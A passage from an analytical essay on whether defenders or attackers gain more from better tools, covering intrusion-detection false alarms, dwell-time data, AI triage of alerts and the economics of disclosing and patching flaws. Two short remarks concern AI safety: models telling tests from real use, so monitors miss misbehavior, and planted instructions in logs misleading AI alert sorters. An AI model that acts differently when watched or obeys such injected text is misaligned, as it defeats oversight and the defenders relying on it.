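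This argument is about the work of checking alarms, which defenders can sometimes manage. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 1,020 alarms in the last row of the table take 170 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. That is unreasonable for a small office, but it may be worthwhile for an organization trying to prevent a catastrophe. It is less worthwhile if the system also stops whatever it flags, because a power grid that shut down equipment at each of 1,000 false alarms would cause the disruption an attacker wants.

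Defenders can also wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. After one alarm from the detector with the 1-in-1,000 false-alarm rate, the odds of a real intrusion are about 1 to 50. By Bayes' rule, a second, independent alarm about the same activity multiplies those odds by 1,000, giving 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent. But alarms are rarely independent. An odd but legitimate backup program, for example, may set off the detector every night. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

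### Why better algorithms did not settle the matter

Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At his site, only about 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. These detectors included all the anomaly detectors for which he had results. The best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to meeting the requirement.

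However, the DARPA tests used simulated network traffic, and the detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them. Their false alarms did not increase in the same way, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks and not the harmless traffic. He thought it was still unclear how well the results would apply to real networks. He also stressed that proving that detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

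In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), network-monitoring researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in products such as spam filters, and in academic papers on intrusion detection, but had rarely been used on working networks. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector often learns only from ordinary traffic, so it has to treat everything unfamiliar as suspicious.

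Ordinary traffic is also full of unfamiliar activity. Networks vary greatly from hour to hour and from one organization to the next, so a detector that performs well on one set of recordings may raise constant alarms elsewhere. Researchers had few realistic public recordings to test on, partly because real traffic contains private information. Mistakes are also more serious than in a task like recommending books, where a shop loses almost nothing by a wrong suggestion, because an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm. And an anomaly detector can flag activity as unusual without giving the analyst any idea whether it is harmful.

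Attackers could also exploit a weakness that Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham had described in 1998. A network monitor may interpret traffic differently from the computer receiving it, so an attack can look harmless to the monitor and still work on the computer. A better detection algorithm does not help if the monitor has misinterpreted the traffic.

Tests of AI systems have a related problem. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer might stage misbehavior to measure how well a monitor catches it. If the monitored model can detect the staging, the monitor may catch less misbehavior in real use than it did in the test.

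### Alarms that nobody acts on

Axelsson assumed that a security officer might tolerate half of all alarms being false. He thought even this was generous, because studies of people who run power stations, steel mills and large ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in the device at that rate. He also cites advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system while a building is in normal use, because the staff are then used to false alarms and will be slower to respond.

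Later surveys suggest that many security teams are in roughly this position. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, reported in 2015 that the organizations it surveyed received nearly 17,000 malware alerts in a typical week. They considered 19 percent of the alerts (more than 3,000) reliable and investigated 4 percent (about 680). These figures are respondents' estimates, and a company selling threat detection paid for the survey.

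Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centers, where analysts handle alarms. Many of the alarms that these analysts called false had correctly detected the activity they were designed to catch, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a tool that intruders also use. To dismiss an alarm like that, an analyst needs to know what the administrator was supposed to be doing that day, and a better general-purpose model does not have this information unless somebody supplies it.

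The best-known case of an ignored alarm is the theft from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed it in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (2014). Target had recently installed a monitoring system from the security company FireEye that ran suspicious programs in a simulated computer. Hackers had already planted software on the shops' payment terminals to copy card numbers. On November 30 they installed more malware to move the numbers out of Target's network, and FireEye's system raised an alarm. Target's monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not stop the intrusion, and more alarms followed.

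The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that feature off. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. The company confirmed the breach only in mid-December, after federal investigators contacted it. By then the hackers had taken about 40 million card numbers.

Target had a good detector, and it gave warning before most or all of the stolen data had left. That is discouraging for premise 2, because an earlier or more powerful detector would have made little difference to a team that did not act on the warnings it got. Switching off automatic deletion is a reasonable choice for a company that expects most alarms to be false and does not want software deleting legitimate programs in the busiest shopping weeks of the year, even if it looks foolish in hindsight.

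### How much sooner defenders find intruders

False alarms have not made detection hopeless. Intruders now go unnoticed for less time than they once did, according to Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Each year it publishes the median dwell time, the number of days between an intruder getting in and somebody discovering it. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reports that the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 24 in 2020. eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015) gives medians of 243 days for 2012, 229 for 2013 and 205 for 2014. The median reached 10 days in 2023, as Google Cloud reported, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

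| Year | Median dwell time, days | Victims who found the intrusion themselves | Investigations involving ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% | – |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% | 14% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% | 25% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% | 23% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% | – |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% | 13% |

Ransomware criminals announce themselves when they demand payment, so a rise in ransomware shortens the median even if nobody has become better at detection. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) summed up the 2023 improvement as "the attacker helped a bit more". In 2025, attackers were the first to tell the victim of the intrusion in 44 percent of ransomware cases.

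The two effects can be separated for 2020, because SecurityWeek gives a median of 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else. The figure without ransomware is about a ninth of the 2011 figure of 416 days, so ransom notes cannot account for most of the decade's fall. They do seem to account for much of the drop from 56 days to 24 between 2019 and 2020. In the Americas, where more than 27 percent of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. It rose from 54 days to 76 in the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases became less common, and from 54 to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

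The improvement outside ransomware continued for at least another year, to 36 days in 2021, according to CIO Dive. Ransomware helped produce the 10-day median of 2023, but it made up only 23 percent of cases that year, too few to produce that median alone. Even if defenders discovered every ransomware case within 10 days, they must also have discovered at least a third of the other intrusions that quickly.

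The mix of cases changed again in 2025. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups Mandiant observed, up from 8 percent, and ransomware accounted for only 13 percent of investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median dwell time rose even though more victims were discovering intrusions themselves. Espionage cases had a median of 122 days, as did cases of North Koreans who obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant made its name investigating espionage, and if most of its 2011 cases were espionage, the fairest comparison is between 416 days and 122. That fall of about 70 percent is large, but much less than the 97 percent suggested by the headline figures.

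It is also hard to say how much of the improvement detection systems caused. The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves has gone up and down since 2014, with no steady rise since 2019. The others learned of it from outsiders, such as the police or a security company, or from the attacker. Stone, a Mandiant director quoted by CIO Dive, credited part of the 2021 improvement to organizations hiring outside firms and sharing more information. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions and those that victims handled without hiring Mandiant.

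Shorter dwell times do not necessarily mean less harm, because attackers have become faster too. Mandiant's red teams, which break into clients' networks with permission to test them, need five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. Detection after 10 days, the median, would often come too late to stop them. When the median dwell time for ransomware fell from 9 days to 5 in 2023, a Mandiant manager quoted by TechTarget suggested that attackers were trying to finish sooner.

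Attackers who prefer to stay hidden have moved to places where detection is weak. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that settle on routers and other devices at the edge of a network, where the usual monitoring software cannot run. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor installed on such devices, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days on average. Many organizations delete their activity records after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they cannot tell how it got in.

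This is displacement, and it gives mixed support to premise 3. Attackers would not need to avoid monitored computers if monitoring did not work, so detection seems to have kept some of its value after attackers adapted. But it protects only the machines that defenders can watch. Something similar may have happened with email. Malicious emails started 22 percent of intrusions in 2022 and 6 percent in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Criminals who telephoned employees and talked them into giving access accounted for 11 percent in 2025. Kutscher attributes the change to better automatic defenses against email. Mandiant also began counting telephone calls separately from emails in 2025, which may explain some of the change.

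### AI that sorts alarms

AI could help most with the step that failed at Target, deciding which alarms deserve attention. An AI model could examine each alarm from the detector that produces 20 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. If it dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real ones, analysts would receive 19 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of real alarms would rise from 2 percent to about 66 percent, but analysts would miss one real alarm a day. This works only if the model does not make the same mistakes as the detector, which is more likely if it can look up information the detector did not have, such as an administrator's work schedule.

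Some of the best evidence that such sorting works comes from a Microsoft experiment. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), James Bono tested the company's AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent's help found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as analysts without it, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. They did not simply accept the agent's judgment when it called an email malicious. However, Microsoft sells the agent, and the experiment does not test the case in which the base rate causes the most trouble, because malicious messages are probably far more common among reported emails than intrusions are among a million activity records.

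Analysts in ordinary work seem to use AI more cautiously. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh et al., 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. They mostly asked it to explain technical records, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve their writing, and made the important decisions themselves. This may save time on each alarm, but someone still has to look at every alarm.

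Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose AI agents that would remember earlier events and connect signs that look harmless separately, such as a strange login today and a scan of the network two months ago. The agents would handle routine cases themselves and pass ambiguous or high-stakes ones to people. Combining weak signs is a sound response to the base-rate problem, for the same reason that a second independent alarm is worth much more than the first. It also gives defenders an advantage even without the best model, because they have months of records from their own network, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

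The pressure to let AI act alone is growing, because people may be too slow. One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access to another, which may then install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may not start work at once, and in one 2025 case it started about 70 minutes later. Mandiant nevertheless advises security teams to treat even routine malware alarms as urgent. A team that already investigates only a small share of its alarms would find that advice hard to follow without automation.

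Attackers can adapt to automated sorting as well. Mandiant has found malware that queries a language model while it runs to help it avoid detection. An AI that sorts alarms also has to read emails, file names and activity records that an attacker may have written, and these can contain instructions meant to mislead it. If the AI can disconnect machines, an attacker may not need to hide, since setting off enough false alarms could cause it to shut down the network it is protecting.

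## When finding and patching flaws helps defenders

A patch stops every attacker who relies on the flaw it removes, while an intrusion detection system has to catch each intruder separately. Patching therefore looks like the most promising case for premise 2, that defenders who get a capability earlier can put protection in place in time. Defenders with better tools for finding bugs could find and fix the flaws first, leaving attackers little to exploit.

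Finding and patching flaws can hurt defenders if attackers would never have found the flaws on their own. Publishing a patch then gives attackers information they can use against anyone who has not installed it. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from the early 2000s by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, argued that this problem was serious enough to make it doubtful that searching for flaws was worthwhile.

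### The life of a flaw

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, describe a flaw's life with six dates:

1. Introduction: developers release software that contains the flaw.
2. Discovery: somebody finds it, perhaps a developer, an outside researcher or an attacker.
3. Exploitation: an attacker uses it. This can happen at any time after discovery, or never.
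4. Disclosure: the developers or a public database announce that it exists.
5. Patch release: the developers publish a patch.
6. Patch installation: the owner of a particular machine installs the patch.

Developers and databases usually record when a flaw was disclosed and when its patch came out. Attackers do not announce when they found it or first used it, and only a machine's owner knows when the machine received the patch. In most studies of patching, researchers therefore rely on the published dates and have to guess the others.

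Attackers can learn a lot by comparing software before and after a patch. If a patch for the OpenBSD flaw described earlier adds the missing check, it shows where the mistake was, and an attacker can then work out what kind of message would crash an unpatched machine. Anyone can read such changes in open-source software, but with other software the attacker has to examine the finished program, which takes more skill. A company can try to hide a security fix in a routine update, but Rescorla was unsure whether that would keep the flaw secret.

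Skilled people used to need weeks to write a working exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organization RAND, found a median of 22 days between finding an exploitable flaw and having a fully working exploit. Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from known flaws in a few hours, for well under $20,000, according to *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026).

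### Rescorla's inequality

Suppose a researcher is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software), the vendor publishes a patch and attackers target the machines that lack it. Rescorla calls the harm from these public attacks Cpub.

If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw, and it does no harm. But there is a probability p that an attacker finds it and uses it in secret, causing harm Cpriv, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch anyway, and the public attacks follow. The expected harm is therefore:

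- if the researcher discloses the flaw: Cpub
- if the researcher keeps quiet: p × (Cpriv + Cpub)

Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

which is the same as

p × Cpriv > (1 − p) × Cpub

The left side is the secret harm that disclosure is expected to prevent. The right side is the public harm that would not have happened without disclosure.

For example, suppose secret use of a flaw would cost $5 million and public attacks $10 million. If attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, silence has an expected cost of $1.5 million (10 percent of the combined $15 million). Disclosure costs $10 million, so the researcher should keep quiet. If their chance is 80 percent, silence has an expected cost of $12 million, and disclosure is better. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 67 percent.

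The case for disclosure also depends on how soon attackers would find the flaw. If they are certain to find it eventually, p is 1 and disclosure is worthwhile however small the secret harm is. But people usually prefer a future harm to the same harm today, so Rescorla discounted future harm at 3 to 12 percent a year. Because attackers might take years to find a given flaw, disclosure is then worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does 12 to 52 percent more harm than discovery by a researcher. The required difference is smaller if attackers would find the flaw sooner. If they would find it in six months, discounting at 12 percent a year would reduce the harm by only about 6 percent.

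Searching early therefore makes the most sense if premise 1 is true and attackers will soon have equal tools. If attackers will not have them soon, the same search could do more harm than good.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Rescorla estimated the value of p in the inequality from the rate at which people were finding flaws. If a program contains 50 flaws and people find ten a year, an attacker has a fair chance of finding any particular one within a few years, and discoveries should become rarer as fewer flaws remain. If it contains 50,000, discoveries continue at a steady rate and two people hardly ever find the same flaw.

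Rescorla examined records of 1,391 flaws, and separately examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. On the reading most favorable to disclosure, half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. On the least favorable reading, the supply of flaws was effectively endless and p was close to zero. He acknowledged that the data were poor. For instance, the database often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made it hard to tell how old a flaw was.

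Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* dated flaws more exactly by using OpenBSD, whose developers keep a public record of every code change. In the seven and a half years from May 1998, people reported 140 flaws, 87 of which had been there from the start. They reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. A statistical model of the decline implied that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end, and that the expected time between reports had grown from about 20 days to 42. Progress was slow, however, since the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

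Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly for its developers' attention to security. If even OpenBSD was not running out of flaws, less careful projects presumably weren't either. But OpenBSD did improve, and that does not show that less careful projects would improve too. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports might mean fewer searchers instead of fewer flaws. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined a decade of flaws and concluded that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did.

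A later study by Shi and colleagues supports the main result. It examined 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. A program becomes less vulnerable only if its developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, as they apparently did in these two projects.

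When a much better bug-finding tool arrives, the number of flaws that can be found grows again, and whoever has the tool benefits. The flaw that entered OpenBSD in 1998 was in the code for nearly all of Ozment and Schechter's study and stayed there for another two decades. Their estimate of 68 percent was based on what people reported using the methods of the time, so it could not include flaws that those methods would never reveal.

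### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can also estimate p more directly by counting how often different people find the same flaw. When a critic objected that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and had not received enough study.

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credit the people who report flaws. Of 182 flaws with credited finders, 14 had at least two independent finders. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted repeated reports of the same flaw in the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, an encryption library. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked how many of the underlying flaws other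 people had made public.

Under Rescorla's inequality, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret use of a flaw is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as harmful as public attacks. The last column of the table gives this threshold.

| Source | What it counts | Found again | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws made public by others within a year | 5.8% | 16 |
| Ozment | Repeated reports to Microsoft before the patch | 7.7% | 12 |
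| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | Repeated reports before public notice of the flaw | 12.7% | 7 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | Repeated reports before public notice of the flaw | 21.9% | 4 |
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws made public by others over 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different lengths of time. Once a vendor has published a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so counts of repeated reports miss those who would have found it later. Ablon and Bogart could follow flaws for years because their collection was secret. Over 90 days, other people publicly disclosed less than 1 percent of the flaws in it.

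The studies also cover different kinds of flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private collections look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report flaws to vendors. Careful reading of code can turn up flaws that fuzzers miss. Herr and colleagues counted only the more serious flaws and included cases in which Google's fuzzers were one of the two finders, reasoning that attackers can run fuzzers too. Rates also vary between programs, and it is hard to tell how much of that variation is chance. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.4 percent, but it is based on two cases.

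None of these figures exactly measures p in Rescorla's inequality, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Repeated reports to Microsoft or Google could overstate that chance, since most people who report flaws to them are not attackers, or understate it, since attackers rarely report anything. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly notes that the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival finds them and keeps them secret.

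These rates also come from a time when mostly people searched for flaws, each with their own habits and tools. Ozment lists similar tools as an obvious reason for two people to find the same flaw, and Herr and colleagues expect a widely available tool to help attackers make the same discoveries. If both sides run equally powerful AI on the same code, p may be much higher. In the toy calculation in the first section, an excellent tool had a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw. An attacker with that tool would find almost everything the defender had found, and disclosure would be worthwhile even if secret use did only about a hundredth as much harm as public attacks.

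### The harm that follows disclosure

The break-even ratios look discouraging for publishing patches. If p is 12.7 percent, publishing breaks even only when secret use does about seven times as much harm as public attacks, and public attacks are usually far more numerous. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș as finding that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

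But the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm, because attackers with a secret exploit can reserve it for valuable victims. Suppose they use one ten times in secret, doing $1 million of damage each time, and then 10,000 times after disclosure, doing $500 of damage each time. The public attacks are a thousand times as numerous, but they do $5 million of damage in total, compared with $10 million for the secret ones. Disclosure would then be worthwhile if p were above one third.

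Attackers can also use a flaw in secret for a long time. Rescorla thought that people would soon notice an exploit in use, and cited an estimate of about a month between discovery and disclosure. Ablon and Bogart found that the exploits in their collection, and the flaws behind them, had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average closer to one year, which is still much longer than Rescorla assumed. The RAND figures therefore affect both sides of the inequality. Rediscovery is rare, which favors silence, but an attacker who does find the flaw may be able to use it for years.

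The most doubtful part of Rescorla's argument is his assumption that public attacks always follow disclosure. Mosk studied the large US companies that later received Mythos Preview and found that, before they had it, attackers exploited only about 1.4 percent of their disclosed flaws within a month. Some of those attacks had begun before disclosure, so disclosure cannot have caused them.

This can reverse the result of the first example, in which p was 10 percent and silence had an expected cost of $1.5 million. If public attacks costing $10 million follow only 1.4 percent of disclosures, disclosure has an expected cost of $140,000. The comparison makes disclosure look better than it is, because the flaws that attackers would find themselves are probably also the ones they would attack after a patch came out. The 1.4 percent also excludes attacks after the first month and attacks on smaller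 vendors' software. Even so, the case against looking for flaws is much weaker if attackers ignore most of the flaws that vendors publish.

### Why vendors and owners are slow

Vendors have good commercial reasons to release software early and fix it later. An early release wins customers, and customers bear most of the losses when a flaw causes harm. Buyers also find it hard to tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they may not pay more for security.

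Vendors also prefer not to rush patches. Ozment describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which vendors without a deadline take longer than is best for society. Researchers who report flaws therefore often threaten to publish them after a fixed time. The CERT Coordination Center, which often mediates between researchers and vendors, had a standard deadline of 45 days when Ozment wrote in 2005. Arora and colleagues separately compared real cases and found that publishing flaws immediately made vendors more likely to produce a patch, and to produce it sooner, but also led to more attacks.

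Some delay in patching is easier to justify. For the 14 Microsoft flaws that more than one person reported, the time from the first known report to the patch ranged from 43 to 758 days. OpenBSD's developers said they could typically write and release a fix with about an hour of work. Ozment attributes a significant part of the difference to testing, because Microsoft's customers need a patch that works with all their other software.

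Owners also worry that a patch will disrupt their systems. Suppose a patch has a 5 percent chance of causing a disruption that costs a company $100,000, for an expected loss of $5,000. If the company waits ten days, other customers will discover most of the bad patches, and the expected loss falls to $1,000. Waiting saves $4,000 but leaves the flaw open. If the daily risk of a $1 million attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from ten days of exposure is about $1,000, and the company should wait. If the daily risk is 1 in 1,000, that loss is about $10,000, and the company should install the patch at once. Testing every patch before installing it can therefore be sensible when attackers are slow to exploit flaws, but it can become reckless as they get faster.

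This calculation leaves out harm to other people. Healey describes how attackers collect large numbers of compromised devices and use them to attack others. If patching an old server costs $2,000 and losing it would cost the owner only $500, the owner will probably leave it unpatched, even if attackers can use it to do $10,000 of damage elsewhere, and a better bug finder would not change that decision.

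### What automatic updates change

With automatic updates, a machine installs the vendor's patch unless somebody intervenes, so most owners don't have to decide whether to patch. Rescorla predicted that wider use of automatic patching would reduce Cpub, the damage from attacks after a flaw is disclosed, and so make disclosure more worthwhile.

In the first example, public attacks did $10 million of harm and secret use did $5 million, so disclosure helped only if p was above 67 percent. If automatic updates reduce the public harm to $1 million, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. That is below the rediscovery rate for Android but still above the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. Searching for flaws can therefore be justified when patching is fast, even if the same search would have been harmful when patching was slow.

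Automatic updates also make a bad patch more dangerous. Microsoft estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. When owners install patches at different times, those who install first find problems before everyone else installs. A vendor can keep some of this benefit by sending an update to a few machines first, but the machines updated last then stay exposed for longer. Rescorla also warned that a fast worm released shortly after disclosure would do great damage even with automatic patching.

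Finding and patching flaws does little to protect many machines. Healey writes that the usual protections for office computers don't cover machines such as industrial equipment, medical devices, satellites and weapons systems, and that companies' defenses usually don't cover home routers and smart appliances. Some of these machines have to run without interruption, and manufacturers may have stopped making patches for others.

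### Three hours and 243 days

According to Healey, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take an average of 243 days to patch a flaw. These figures suggest that attackers have about eight months to exploit each new flaw before organizations patch it.

Healey does not explain how either figure was measured, and the two figures probably describe different sets of flaws. The table compares them with two figures from Mosk, one from a 2026 study by Jibunoh and colleagues.

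| Figure | Measured from | Measured to | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (Healey) | Disclosure | First confirmed attack | Not stated |
| 1.4% exploited (Mosk) | Disclosure | One month later | Flaws disclosed by large US companies |
| Median 9 days, mean 34 (Jibunoh and colleagues, cited by Mosk) | Detection of an attack | Patch | Zero-days |
| 243 days (Healey) | Not stated | Patching by organizations | Not stated |

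The three-hour figure can only describe flaws that attackers exploited, because the others have no first attack to measure. If Mosk's rate is typical, attackers exploit about 14 of every 1,000 disclosed flaws within a month. A three-hour gap might be right for many of those 14, but it would not apply to the other 986.

Zero-days can also distort such an average. Attackers exploit a zero-day before its disclosure, so the gap is zero or negative. If defenders get better at noticing zero-day attacks, more of them enter the records and the average gap shrinks, even if attackers have become no quicker at turning patches into exploits. A fall from ten months to three hours could reflect both this effect and a real increase in attackers' speed.

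The 243-day average could instead overstate the typical delay, because a few neglected machines can raise it a lot. If a company patches nine machines in ten days and forgets the tenth for 2,340 days, its average is 243 days, but its median is ten. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the time taken to produce patches for more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. Patching times were heavy-tailed, which means that very long delays were much more common than a bell curve would suggest. However, the data concern developers fixing their code, and owners who install the fixes may behave differently.

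Rescorla cites evidence that owners also patched faster when attackers were exploiting a flaw very actively, as with the Code Red worm. So the flaws that attackers exploit within three hours are probably not the ones that organizations leave open for 243 days. A more useful figure would be the share of machines still unpatched when attacks begin, counting only flaws that attackers use.

The speed of attack still matters. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every 30 days. An attacker who needs ten months to write an exploit will find only about 0.1 percent of machines still unpatched, but one who needs three hours will find 99.7 percent. If automatic updates reach half of the remaining machines every day, the faster attacker still finds about 92 percent unpatched. Updates would have to reach half of the remaining machines every hour to reduce this to about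 12 percent.

AI could speed up patching as well as attacks, but equal improvements might not be enough to prevent more successful attacks. Yun and colleagues model unpatched flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Suppose 100 flaws enter the queue each month and attackers reach 10 percent of them first, so ten exploits succeed. If AI doubles the speed of finding, patching and attacking, attackers may still reach only 10 percent first, but 200 flaws now enter each month and 20 exploits succeed. Yun and colleagues show that the increase can be more than proportional, partly because a longer queue spreads the defenders' limited effort over more flaws. In simulations based on the open-source data, adjusting the patching effort as conditions changed reduced the average number of unpatched flaws by more than 90 percent with the same total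 budget.

A head start is most useful to organizations that can patch before anyone discloses the flaw. A company that runs a program only on its own servers can find a flaw, fix every copy and announce it afterwards, so attackers learn nothing they can use. If customers run the program on their own machines, the company has to publish the patch first and hope they install it quickly. Healey expects AI defenses to benefit mainly a "security one percent" with enough money and skill, along with people protected by the large AI companies and platforms.

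## Defenses that removed a whole method of attack

A patch removes one flaw, and attackers can look for another. Some defenses close off a whole method of attack, or make it impractical for most attackers, without anyone needing to recognize a particular virus or intruder. These defenses are the best examples supporting premise 3, that protection still holds once attackers have equal tools. If a computer blocks every unexpected connection from the internet, an attacker gains little from a better program for exploiting such connections.

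### Internet worms and the default firewall

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science student at Cornell, released a worm that infected about 10 percent of the then tiny internet in under 24 hours, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 article by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins. Worms became a regular problem around 2000, when huge numbers of computers ran the same Microsoft software. Healey, who was defending an investment bank at the time, recalls worms taking down large parts of the internet every few months.

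Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Slammer spread through its database software in January 2003, and the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds until the traffic clogged networks and slowed the spread. It still reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Slammer had no destructive payload, and the traffic alone did the damage. Healey's bank cut itself off from the internet for a week. Blaster followed in August 2003, through a flaw in Windows itself.

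Microsoft had already published patches for all three flaws, in Slammer's case six months earlier. Many computer owners had not installed them, and nobody could install the patch in the ten minutes Slammer took to spread.

Citing the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's best estimates, Healey puts the economic losses from the worms of 1999 to 2004 at more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $40 billion a year. The total seems to include losses from worms such as ILOVEYOU, which spread by email, so no single defense could have prevented all of it.

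Microsoft's best-known response came in early 2002, after Code Red. According to Scott Shapiro's history of hacking, *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, which Healey quotes, 8,500 employees stopped developing new features for Windows while security engineers spent two months retraining Microsoft's staff to design secure software. That is roughly 1,400 years of working time. The retraining may have made later flaws rarer, but it did not stop Slammer and Blaster, which both came a year later. Blaster's flaw was present even in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft released after the retraining.

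In August 2004 Microsoft also blocked worms such as Blaster more directly, with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default. A firewall controls which network connections a computer accepts. Blaster spread by sending an unrequested message to a Windows service that was waiting for connections from other machines. With the firewall on, the message never reached the service, so it did not matter whether the service had a flaw. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default and most owners left it off.

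A toy calculation shows why having the firewall on by default mattered. Suppose that without firewalls, each infected machine would infect 20 others before its owner cleaned it. If 30 percent of owners switch on a firewall, each infected machine still infects 14 others, and the worm spreads nearly as well as before. If the firewall is on by default and protects 96 percent of machines, each infected machine infects only 0.8 others on average, so the outbreak dies out even though one machine in 25 is still exposed.

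The run of large Windows worms ended soon afterward. Healey partly credits Microsoft's security changes and the growth of a security industry that sold several layers of defense. He also points to a change in the attackers, as professional criminals and spies became more active from the mid-2000s and relied more on deception. Someone who wants to steal passwords quietly has little reason to release a worm that knocks out the internet, so the worms might have declined somewhat even without the firewall.

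Conficker is a partial exception to the decline, but the way it spread suggests that the firewall mattered. From November 2008 it infected millions of Windows computers, partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Office computers often accept file-sharing connections from each other, so the firewall protected them less from other computers in the office than from computers outside it. Conficker also guessed weak passwords and copied itself onto USB drives. Somebody still wanted to build a large worm, but it had to get around the firewall. WannaCry later spread through file sharing as well.

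Attackers also turned worms on devices that lacked these protections. Hutchins recalls an explosion in 2017 of worms that infected internet-connected gadgets. He expects that an empty web server put online today would receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day on the ports attackers commonly try. So attackers still try the old method, but worms no longer overrun ordinary Windows computers every few months. By the tests in the first section, this is a durable advantage for defenders on those computers, with some displacement of attacks to other devices and to deception.

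### Macros in Office documents

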